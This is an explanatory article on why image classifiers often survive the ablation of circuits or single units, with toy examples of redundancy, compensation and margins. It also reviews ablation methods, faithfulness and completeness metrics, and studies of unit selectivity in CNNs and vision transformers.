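# How vision networks survive the ablation of a circuit: redundancy and compensation

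## Vision networks, circuits and ablation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "sports car" or "tabby cat". Instead of following rules written by hand, it learns through training, which adjusts millions of numerical weights until the labels come out right. People can't tell how the trained network works just by reading those weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work this out by finding the parts of the network that carry out particular steps and describing what each part computes.

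Such a description needs to be tested. Researchers commonly disable the part, run the network again, and see what it can no longer do, much like lesion studies in neuroscience. Image classifiers survive this surprisingly often, and interpreting their survival is harder than it looks.

### Convolutional networks

A colour photograph enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across these grids. At every position a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so it gives a high value wherever the image matches its pattern. The grid of values that one filter produces is a channel. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, set out the arithmetic. The filter for output channel *j* holds one small grid of weights,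 called a kernel, for each input channel *i*, and

$$A_j = \sum_i w_{ji} * A_i + b_j$$

where *A* stands for a channel, the asterisk for the sliding multiplication, and *b* for a constant, the bias. A simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, then sets negative values to zero. The next layer takes these channels as its input and repeats the process with filters of its own. After the last layer the network averages each channel over the whole image and takes weighted sums of the averages, one for each class.

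The standard network for this kind of research is InceptionV1, a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's main layers are nine groups of parallel convolutions, named mixed3a to mixed5b. *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualising such networks, gives its top-5 accuracy as 89.5%, meaning that the right class is among its five best guesses for 89.5% of images. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying its individual channels. In *Zoom In* (2020), they report detectors for edges and curves in the early layers and for wheels and floppy ears in later ones.

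### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped the sliding filters. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in ViT-Base), and the network adds to it a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that corresponds to no part of the image. The network predicts the class from this token at the end.

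Two kinds of block then alternate. An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. For each vector in the sequence, a head computes a weight for every vector in the sequence and outputs a weighted mixture of their contents. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each vector separately, using two layers of weights with a nonlinearity between them. ViT-Base has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in total.

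Neither kind of block overwrites what it reads. Each adds its output to the vector already there, and this running total is the residual stream. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use the additive structure to trace circuits in ViTs. The final state of the stream is

$$r_{\text{final}} = r_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} a_h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m_k$$

where $r_0$ is the embedded image and each further term is what one component wrote. A researcher can therefore take out one head's contribution by plain subtraction. What happens afterwards is less simple, because every later block reads the altered total, and each block first rescales the vector it reads to a standard size.

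### Logits and margins

Both architectures output one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the network's answer, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the others. If an image shows a sports car, and "sports car" has a logit of 12 while the next highest class, "minivan", has 9, the margin is 3. An intervention that cuts the margin to 1 removes two thirds of it, but the network still classifies the image correctly.

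### The car circuit

A unit is a single component of a network that can be deleted: a channel of a convolutional layer, a neuron or an attention head. A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that researchers think carries out one identifiable computation. This is a hypothesis about the network and may be wrong.

One of the best-known examples is the car circuit in the middle of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a unit in layer mixed4c that responds to cars, and traced its strongest inputs to three units in the previous layer, mixed4b: one responds to car windows, one to car bodies and one to wheels. Anyone can check in the weights that windows excite the car unit when they appear at the top of its field of view, and wheels when they appear at the bottom. In the layer after mixed4c, no unit is a pure car detector, and the car signal spreads over several units that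 mostly respond to dogs.

Hamblin and colleagues point out that a diagram of the recipe with three connections ignores every other connection into the car unit, and they ask what justifies the choice. In their own experiments, they took 60 channels from each of several ImageNet networks, including InceptionV1, removed most of the kernels feeding each channel, and measured how well its responses to 2,000 images were preserved. Keeping the kernels with the largest weights worked less well than keeping those that a gradient calculation marked as important. A large weight is therefore an imperfect sign that a connection matters, which gives some reason to doubt the evidence for the recipe.

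Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) checked the car circuit separately in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. They ranked units by how strongly their activity on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars influenced the next layer. With five units allowed per layer, their method recovered all four units of the original circuit: 237, 373 and 491 in mixed4b, and 447 in mixed4c. It also found other units, which responded to car features too. The original four therefore look like real car units, but they are not the only ones, and the others may include duplicate features (units that respond to the same thing as another unit in the same network).

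### Three ways to delete a unit

Ablation means replacing the output of a unit or circuit so that it no longer carries its information, while leaving the network's weights unchanged. In ordinary network pruning, engineers remove parts and then retrain the rest to recover the lost performance. If an ablated network were retrained, it might relearn the missing computation, and the experiment would then measure what the network could learn to do without the part.

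Something has to go in the place of the deleted output, and there are three usual choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car unit adds up its three inputs, subtracts 6, and sets any negative result to zero. On a photograph of a sports car the window unit gives 5, the body unit 4 and the wheel unit 8, so the car unit gives 5 + 4 + 8 − 6 = 11. Over a large and varied set of images the wheel unit averages 2. Ablating the wheel unit then has these effects:

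| Ablation of the wheel unit | Value put in | Car unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 2 | 5 |
| Resample, from a photograph of a dog | 1 | 4 |
| Resample, from a photograph of a pickup | 7 | 10 |

Zero ablation removes a unit's entire output, including its average level. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value and found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. Later units may rely on the average level as a constant, so a badly chosen replacement value can do harm unrelated to the missing information.

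Mean ablation keeps the background level and removes only what varies between inputs. The result depends on which inputs go into the average. If the researcher averages over photographs of cars alone, the wheel unit's mean might be 7, and "ablating" it would change almost nothing. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with text. Their task was to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two, and averaging over sentences of that form would have preserved information that helps with the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of circuits in ViTs, uses the median instead of the mean.

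Resample ablation replaces a unit's output with its output on another image, called the donor. The network really produces this value, which helps keep strange inputs from reaching later layers, but the value also carries information about the donor. If the donor contains wheels, the wheel signal stays nearly intact, as the last row of the table shows. Żukowska and colleagues make the donor by cutting the object out of the original photograph and filling the gap with an image model, so that the two images differ in little besides the object.

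### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers can use ablation to test a circuit in two opposite ways. They can ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is the circuit's faithfulness. Or they can ablate only the circuit and measure how fully the behaviour disappears, which is its completeness.

Let *m* be a measure of the behaviour, such as the average margin on pictures of cars. Write *m*(*M*) for its value in the intact network, *m*(*C*) for its value when only the circuit still works, *m*(*M*∖*C*) for its value when only the circuit is ablated, and *m*(∅) for its value when everything is. Then

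$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on both. The first formula comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which applies it to language models; the second is 1 minus the same formula applied to everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and completeness tests whether it is necessary, and a circuit can easily have one property without the other. Suppose the margin is 9 in the intact network, −1 with everything ablated, 7 with only the car circuit, and 8 with only the car circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 8/10 because the circuit alone recovers most of the margin, and completeness is 1/10 because ablating the circuit lowers the margin only slightly.

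Definitions of completeness differ somewhat between papers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as the share of the behaviour that survives the ablation, so a perfect score is 0. The ViT study with the median values uses the same definition but reports 1 minus the result. Wang and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that a complete circuit contain all the units the model uses for the task. Żukowska and colleagues leave completeness out of their definition of a circuit. They also do not normalise faithfulness, and accept a circuit if the network's performance on the circuit alone is no more than a small tolerance below the full network's.

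These differences matter because a high completeness score can be easy to achieve. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods in language models, warns that ablating only part of a circuit can easily reduce performance, so a collapse does not show that the researcher has found the whole circuit. The figures in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* support this. Its circuits consist of features, patterns that an auxiliary network extracts from the residual stream. In an ordinary supervised ViT, the best circuits had a completeness of 99.6%, averaged over circuits of different sizes, while features picked at random reached 78.1%. The gap in faithfulness was far wider, 94.1% against 30.2%, which suggests that breaking a network takes much less knowledge of it than running it on a few chosen parts.

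One weakness of a high faithfulness score is that several circuits may achieve it. Żukowska and colleagues kept fewer than 10% of the connections in a ViT-Base and still got nearly perfect accuracy on the class they were studying. But when they repeated the search for the same class with different sample images, they got different circuits. The overlap (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either) was between 0.6 and 0.8. They interpret this as a sign of real redundancy in the network. It may be, but a search that removes connections one at a time would also return different circuits if many connections were nearly equally important. In either case, if two circuits are each sufficient, the connections found in only one of them cannot be necessary.

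### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen network's internal activations to predict a concept, such as whether an image contains a wheel. Its accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of those activations predicts the concept, whether or not the network uses that information.

### The puzzle

Rajaram and colleagues fine-tuned InceptionV1 on composite pictures, each combining objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and a pair of pyjamas. The network learned to name the combination, and they then tried to delete the circuit for one of the two objects. When they chose the units by the size of their weights, as Olah and colleagues had done for the car circuit, the deletion had a negligible effect on accuracy, much like deleting random units. Deleting units chosen by their influence on the next layer had a far larger effect. The experiment did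 not test the car circuit, and the deletion was narrow. It zeroed the first layer of the circuit but let this affect only the circuit's own units in the next layer, while all the other units there kept their normal values.

However, the same could happen to a circuit supported by much stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher ablates the window, body and wheel detectors in mixed4b, together with the car unit they feed, and InceptionV1 still distinguishes minivans from sports cars as well as before. That is a null result, meaning that the measured behaviour does not detectably change after the ablation. The classifier can do this task without the circuit, even though the weights combine windows, bodies and wheels into a car detector and the units respond to cars in the intact network.

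## Why an unchanged output does not prove that a circuit is unused

From a null result like this one, it is a short step to concluding that InceptionV1 does not use its car circuit. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. If a network uses circuit A, ablating A changes the output.
2. Ablating A did not change the output.
3. So the network does not use A.

Steps 1 and 2 entail step 3, so any fault must lie in one of them. Step 1, that ablating a circuit the network uses would change the output, fails whenever another part of the network can do circuit A's work. Similarly, a twin-engined airliner can keep flying after one engine stops, even though both engines were working before. Step 2, that the output did not change, is also uncertain because researchers rarely compare whole outputs. They usually record only whether the answer is still right, and the logits may have changed considerably even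 when it is.

A network "uses" circuit A if A's output helps produce the answer when the network is intact. If ablating A doesn't change the output, the network may still use A, but it doesn't need A, at least for the images and measure tested.

### Five situations behind a null result

Suppose a network detects cars in photographs (all the numbers here are invented). A signal *x* from the earlier layers is 4 when the photograph contains a car and 0 otherwise. Two units, A and B, receive this signal, and the car logit depends only on them. The strongest other class, "truck", has a logit of 1, and the rest have −1 or less. In each of the five networks below, a photograph of a car produces a car logit of 4, a margin of 3 over "truck". The researcher zero-ablates A and gets a null result.

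In the simplest network, units A and B both copy the signal, so A = B = 4, but the next layer gives A a weight of zero, so the car logit is just B. Ablating A leaves the logit unchanged, and the usual conclusion that A is unused is correct, even though A responds to every car and a linear probe could read "car" from it perfectly.

Now let the car logit be max(A, B), which a network with ReLUs can compute as B + relu(A − B). The logit stays at 4 if either unit is ablated alone and falls to 0 only if both are. It would be odd to call A unused. If B were 3.9 instead of 4, the logit would equal A's value, but ablating A would still lower it by only 0.1.

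B can also be a dormant backup, a unit that has little effect until another unit is ablated. Let A = *x*, B = relu(*x* − A), and the car logit be A + B. When *x* = 4, A suppresses B to relu(4 − 4) = 0 in the intact network and supplies the whole logit. Ablating A removes the suppression, so B becomes relu(4 − 0) = 4 and the logit stays at 4. This is complete compensation, meaning that a change in what later units contribute fully offsets the loss.

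A network can survive an ablation without any backup if its margin is large enough. Let A and B each pass on half of the signal, so that A = B = 2, and let the car logit be their sum. Ablating A cuts the logit from 4 to 2 and the margin over "truck" from 3 to 1, so the network still answers "car". Ablating both cuts the margin to −1, and the network answers "truck". The units don't back each other up, because each deletion lowers the logit by 2 and the joint deletion lowers it by 4. The interaction (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects) is therefore zero. A researcher who only counts right answers may well think that the units do back each other up, because only the joint deletion changes the answer.

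Finally, the measure may be too coarse. Suppose the car logit equals A alone, and B copies the signal but doesn't affect the logit. Without A, the logit drops to 0 and the network answers "truck" for every car. But top-5 accuracy doesn't change, because "car" still ranks second. Averaging can also hide an effect. If A matters for only 10 of 10,000 test images, and the network gets all ten wrong without it, accuracy falls by just 0.1 percentage points.

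The table gives the car margin after each ablation. A positive margin means that the network still answers "car".

| Situation | Car logit | Without A | Without B | Without both | B's activity once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is irrelevant | B | 3 | −1 | −1 | stays at 4 |
| Either unit suffices | max(A, B) | 3 | 3 | −1 | stays at 4 |
| B is a dormant backup | A + B, with B = relu(*x* − A) | 3 | 3 | −1 | rises from 0 to 4 |
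| The margin absorbs the loss | A + B, with A = B = *x*/2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | stays at 2 |
| The measure is too coarse | A | −1 | 3 | −1 | stays at 4 |

Three of these networks look the same if only correct answers are counted. Each still classifies correctly when either A or B is ablated, but fails when both are. The margins identify the network whose units add their contributions, and B's activity identifies the one with a dormant backup. A failure after ablating A and B together doesn't show that A contributes, because the network would also fail if A were irrelevant and the classification depended entirely on B. Only ablating B alone reveals this. Recording only top-5 accuracy would give a null result in every cell.

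This assumes that the researcher knows where B is. In a real network, she has to pick a candidate from thousands of units. If she picks the wrong one, ablating it along with A will do nothing, just as it would if neither unit mattered. A null result is therefore no better evidence of redundancy than of disuse. A claim of redundancy needs some evidence of a backup, meaning units whose removal does more damage once A is gone, on a measure as sensitive as the margin.

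### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have studied cases like these for decades, and many start by asking whether the effect would still have happened without the supposed cause. In Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and her throw seems to count as a cause if the bottle would not have shattered without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the best-known theory of this type is David Lewis's, published in 1973. In Lewis's theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without C.

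The simple test fails when Billy also throws a rock, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by the test neither throw caused anything. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which overdetermining causes are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

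In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. Lewis accepted that an event can cause an effect that does not depend on it directly, if a chain of dependence connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that doubts about preemption later led him to revise his theory fairly radically.

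*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) extends the problem to neural networks. Ablation is the same kind of test, so researchers who ablate one unit at a time will miss the same kinds of causes. The *n* neurons in a layer are *n* simultaneous causes, and some of them probably have similar downstream effects.

Mueller's example is a pair of neurons feeding a third whose response levels off. To put numbers on it, suppose that each of the pair sends 6 and that the third outputs σ(A + B − 3), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The output is 0.9999 with both inputs, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Ablating one neuron lowers the output by about 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by about 0.95. A search that ablates one unit at a time could easily miss the pair.

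These puzzles concern all-or-nothing events, but Mueller argues that they also apply to networks, which deal in continuous quantities. Even a partial cause should have a measurable effect in a network, but researchers usually set a threshold and keep only the components with larger effects, which turns the graded result into a yes or no.

Of the five toy networks, the one with max(A, B) is a case of overdetermination, and the one with the dormant backup is a case of preemption. The other three are neither. In one, the ablated unit is irrelevant, so there is no cause to miss. In the other two, where the margin absorbs the loss or the measure is too coarse, the ablation changes the logits but the researcher fails to record it. Mueller concedes a similar point, that when several components contribute to the same effect, their contributions often just add up, and each can then be discovered.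 As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although there were examples of preemption, including the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

In the toy network, B replaces A completely when A is ablated, so the output does not change and a search that ablates one unit at a time misses both. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about both preemption and overdetermination, where removing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome unchanged. Mueller writes that in preemption an ordinary ablation would discover the active cause and miss only the backup, which is right when the backup is incomplete. If the car logit were A + B/2, for example, ablating A would lower it from 4 to 2, and ablating B as well would lower it to 0.

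The same 2026 paper uses the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's modified definition of an actual cause, which lets the investigator hold other variables at their actual values while removing the suspected cause. For the dormant backup, this means holding B at 0, its value in the intact network, while ablating A. The car logit then falls from 4 to 0, so A counts as a cause. The method does not help with max(A, B), because B's actual value is 4 and the logit stays at 4, just as it does when A is irrelevant.

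Mueller also recommends the reverse experiment, injecting a high activation into a unit on an input where it is inactive. If A is set to 4 on a photograph without a car (*x* = 0), the car logit rises to 4 in the max network and in the network with the dormant backup, but stays at 0 in a network where A is irrelevant. Injection can therefore distinguish a duplicated unit from an ignored one, which ablating A alone cannot do. But it shows only that a unit can drive the output. Injecting 4 into the dormant backup also raises the logit to 4, even though that unit is inactive on every photograph as long as A works.

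### Why a search for a small circuit discards duplicates

Many circuits come from automatic searches, which tend to discard duplicates. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the greedy procedure behind many of these searches. It starts with the whole network, goes through the components in some order, and drops each one whose removal leaves the rest faithful. Żukowska and colleagues search the connections of a ViT this way, dropping a connection if its removal barely reduces the target logit difference.

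If the procedure is run on max(A, B) and tests A first, it removes A because B alone still gives a logit of 4. It then keeps B because removing B as well would reduce the logit to 0. The result is the circuit {B}, or {A} if the order is reversed. Either circuit has a faithfulness of 1 even though it contains only half of the mechanism. Its completeness is 0, because ablating it in the full network leaves the other component, which still produces a logit of 4.

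If B is a dormant backup for A and the search tests A first, it removes A, B becomes active, and the search returns {B}, even though B is inactive whenever the intact network is shown a car. Even when units' contributions simply add, a search that requires only a correct answer will discard one of two units that each supply half of the logit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort connections into three kinds of logic gate. At an AND gate the receiving component needs all of its inputs, at an OR gate any one is enough, and at an ADDER gate the inputs sum. They derive that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The choice of that one is arbitrary and depends on the order of the search or, for methods that learn a mask over the connections,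 on the mask's starting values.

Chen and colleagues tested OR, AND and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small. Removing one connection from an OR gate did little. At AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two, and at ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is partly true by construction, because they had classed a connection as OR if a search by deletion missed it but a search that restores normal activity to a corrupted run found it. Better evidence is that almost all the connections into an OR gate came from components with the same function, as one would expect of real duplicates.

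The rule is reversed for completeness, where the smallest circuit needs every OR and ADDER connection but only one connection from each AND gate. Removing a circuit can therefore break a behaviour that the circuit alone can hardly produce. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports an example built from single neurons, with a completeness of 95.2% but a faithfulness of only 23.0%, no better than that of random neurons.

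Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a set of components without which no circuit is faithful. They prove that, as long as adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every faithful circuit. For max(A, B), the faithful circuits include {A} and {B}, so the blocking set has to be {A, B}. To stop a behaviour, an ablation therefore has to remove at least one component from every faithful circuit, and a search that returns one circuit does not list the others. In their experiments on small image classifiers, they looked for blocking sets of up to three components. Blocking sets in a large network might be far larger, and the number of combinations to try grows very quickly with their size.

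A changed output can also mislead researchers, as a toy example shows. The example's output is the exclusive-or of six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two of the six carry the same signal, so they always cancel out. Removing only one of them makes the output wrong, but removing both does not. A researcher who ablated one component at a time would call each of the two essential, though together they contribute nothing.

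Arbitrary choices among duplicates could help explain why Żukowska and colleagues got different circuits from repeated searches of a ViT. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models, using input words of different frequencies. The circuits differed in structure, but the connections specific to one frequency band also worked in the others. The researchers suggest that greedy pruning has to choose among redundant connections and returns one of many interchangeable circuits. However, a core shared by most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. So, as with the ViT, some of the connections that varied may not have been duplicates.

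### Completeness in Granular Concept Circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, ablated whole circuits in image classifiers and compared the damage with that from other deletions. Their method builds several circuits for one photograph, each meant to represent one concept. For a picture of a scoreboard, it found 17, including circuits for flags, a clock and the sky. The method starts from the units whose response to the photograph ranks in the top 1% across all images. It zeroes each one and identifies the units in the next layer that lose the most activity. It keeps those that share enough of their most activating images with the starting unit, then repeats the step from them.

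Researchers zeroed all the units in the circuits and measured the average logit for 100 ImageNet photographs. They then repeated this with the same number of units from outside the circuits, and again with the same number chosen at random.

| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without units outside them | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
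| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

Removing the circuits lowered the logit by 8.60 on average, while removing random units lowered it by 2.35. For units outside the circuits, the paper reports an average drop of 1.74, but its own rows average 1.60.

For transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead, because a transformer rescales its activations in a way that can shrink differences between logits even when the decision changes. Logits can therefore understate an effect, although they are a finer measure than accuracy. Removing the circuits reduced accuracy from 76.61% to 58.47% in a ViT, from 81.92% to 36.92% in a Swin transformer, and from 62.19% to 23.78% in CLIP-ViT. Deleting random units lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on average, and the ViT's accuracy rose slightly, to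 77.19%. These small changes are not evidence that the random units had backups.

The circuits clearly contain units that matter, but they may not be complete. Kwon and colleagues test completeness by deleting units outside the circuits, but completeness can also mean how fully the behaviour disappears when the circuits themselves are deleted. Those results vary a lot. ResNet50 lost 63% of its logit, MobileNetV3 lost only 25%, and the ViT kept about three quarters of its accuracy. A lower logit also does not necessarily mean a smaller margin, since the logits of rival classes may have fallen too.

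Something outside the circuits evidently lets the ViT keep giving correct answers. It could be duplicates, a backup that became active after the ablation, more margin than the correct answer needs, or units that were active all along but that the method failed to find. The comparison with outside units cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it deletes those units while the circuits are still running, when losing a duplicate or a dormant backup has no visible effect. To find one, an experimenter would have to delete the outside units after removing the circuits.

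In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues loosened the threshold for including units in circuits in ResNet50. The circuits grew, but deleting them did about the same damage as before. They hypothesize that only a small part of the network processes any one photograph and the rest is redundant, by which they seem to mean superfluous. The experiment does not show that the extra units could take over from the circuit, since the result would be the same if those units had no bearing on the photograph.

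## Why deleting a single unit rarely harms an image classifier

Deleting almost any single unit of an image classifier barely reduces its accuracy. From 2018 onwards, researchers argued over whether this means that single units don't matter, even those with an obvious meaning. Much of the disagreement arose because they measured different things.

### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether a network depends most on the units that respond to one particular class. These units are the easiest to describe, so interpretability research had paid them a lot of attention. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's preference with a class selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

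$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average activity on the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit equally active on every class and 1 for a unit active on only one.

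They tested a small fully connected network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They zeroed one unit at a time (a whole channel in the convolutional networks) and recorded how much the loss on test images increased. The loss is the number that training minimises, and it rises when the network gives the correct class a lower probability.

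A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. On ImageNet, deleting selective channels did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

The −0.428 correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it is weak evidence against object detectors in the later layers. Deletions did more damage in early layers than in later ones, and selectivity increased with depth, so pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, they found that the early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation and that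 the later layers showed no relationship. The absence of any relationship in the later layers is still surprising if selective units are important for classification.

They concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers. But they had measured selectivity only for classes, and they warned that the result might not extend to features such as curves or wheels.

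Mean ablation also did more damage than zero ablation in the CIFAR-10 networks, even though zero might seem the more arbitrary value. A possible reason is that a ReLU unit outputs zero on many images, so later layers often received zeros from it during training, whereas the unit may rarely output its average.

### Deleting more and more units

Morcos and colleagues also deleted units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its image, so a network can only learn it by memorising. A network that has memorised random labels can't do well on new images, so they measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100%. In the two convolutional networks, they deleted channels from the last three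 layers only.

The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy after fewer deletions, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster decline. Of 200 networks trained on the same unshuffled CIFAR-10 data, the five that did best on new images withstood more deletions than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with various training settings, the correlation between robustness to deletion and test accuracy was 0.914.

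Morcos and colleagues' explanation was that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to hit something the network uses. On this account, a network that generalises well survives because it uses fewer of its units, and other units don't have to compensate for the deleted ones. Accuracy would also stay steady if the network had duplicates of the deleted units, so random deletions alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

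### Accuracy class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong measure of a unit's importance. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, each on both ImageNet and Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then zeroed single units and measured accuracy on each class separately.

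One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responds to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, the largest drop in any class from deleting a single conv5 unit. For more than half of the units in that layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

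For each class, they then deleted conv5 units one after another, always choosing the unit whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. The first five deletions lowered accuracy by an average of 28 points across classes, and the first ten by more than 40. Deleting random units barely changed accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues write all these losses with a per cent sign, but the figures are percentage points, because they define a drop as the difference between two accuracies. Average accuracy starts at 50.6%, so removing five units loses a little over half of it and removing ten loses about four fifths. These losses are probably slightly overstated, because the search seems to choose the units and measure the damage on the same images.

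Reporting the worst-hit of 365 classes could mislead, because any disturbance will hurt some classes more than others by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by deleting random directions, which are mixtures of many units, instead of single units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy this way, so picking the largest of many losses doesn't fully explain the damage from deleting single units.

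In the Places AlexNet, deleting more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, consistent with the findings of Morcos and colleagues, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Given a unit's selectivity for every class, a simple classifier correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of units in networks it had not been trained on, far better than random guessing among 365 classes.

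### How both results can be true

Places has the same number of test images for each class, so the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class drops. A 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or 0.14 points. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms together lower it by about 0.10 points, half the drop that Zhou and colleagues measured for the bed unit. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a 50-point loss on one class would lower overall accuracy by 0.05 points.

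Averaging accuracy over all classes also understates the importance of selective units. Suppose that in a classifier with 365 scene classes, one unit adds 1 point of accuracy to each of 100 classes, and another adds 50 points to a single class. Deleting the first lowers overall accuracy by 0.27 points and deleting the second lowers it by 0.14, so the unselective unit looks twice as important.

Averaging accuracy over classes can't explain everything Morcos and colleagues found. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is hard to miss. Yet many highly selective units in the MNIST network had very little effect on the loss when deleted. Either other units compensated for them, or the network hardly used them.

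Deleting the bed unit lowered accuracy on bedrooms by 15 points, but the network still recognised many of them. It might have used a second bed detector or relied on lamps and curtains. Zhou and colleagues did not test these explanations, which would have required deleting the bed unit together with the units that might back it up.

### Training networks without selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, criticised the method both earlier papers had used, partly because deleting units one at a time overlooks duplicates. They cited Amjad, Liu and Geiger, who got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they deleted single units, but when they deleted units cumulatively, found signs that selectivity is beneficial. This fits redundancy, but it also fits units making small, separate contributions, if the margin can absorb the loss of one but not of many.

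Their other objection applies even to a network without any duplicates. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. It can show what the trained network uses, but not whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

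The mean is taken over the units in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

| Network and data | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
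| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | about −1 point |

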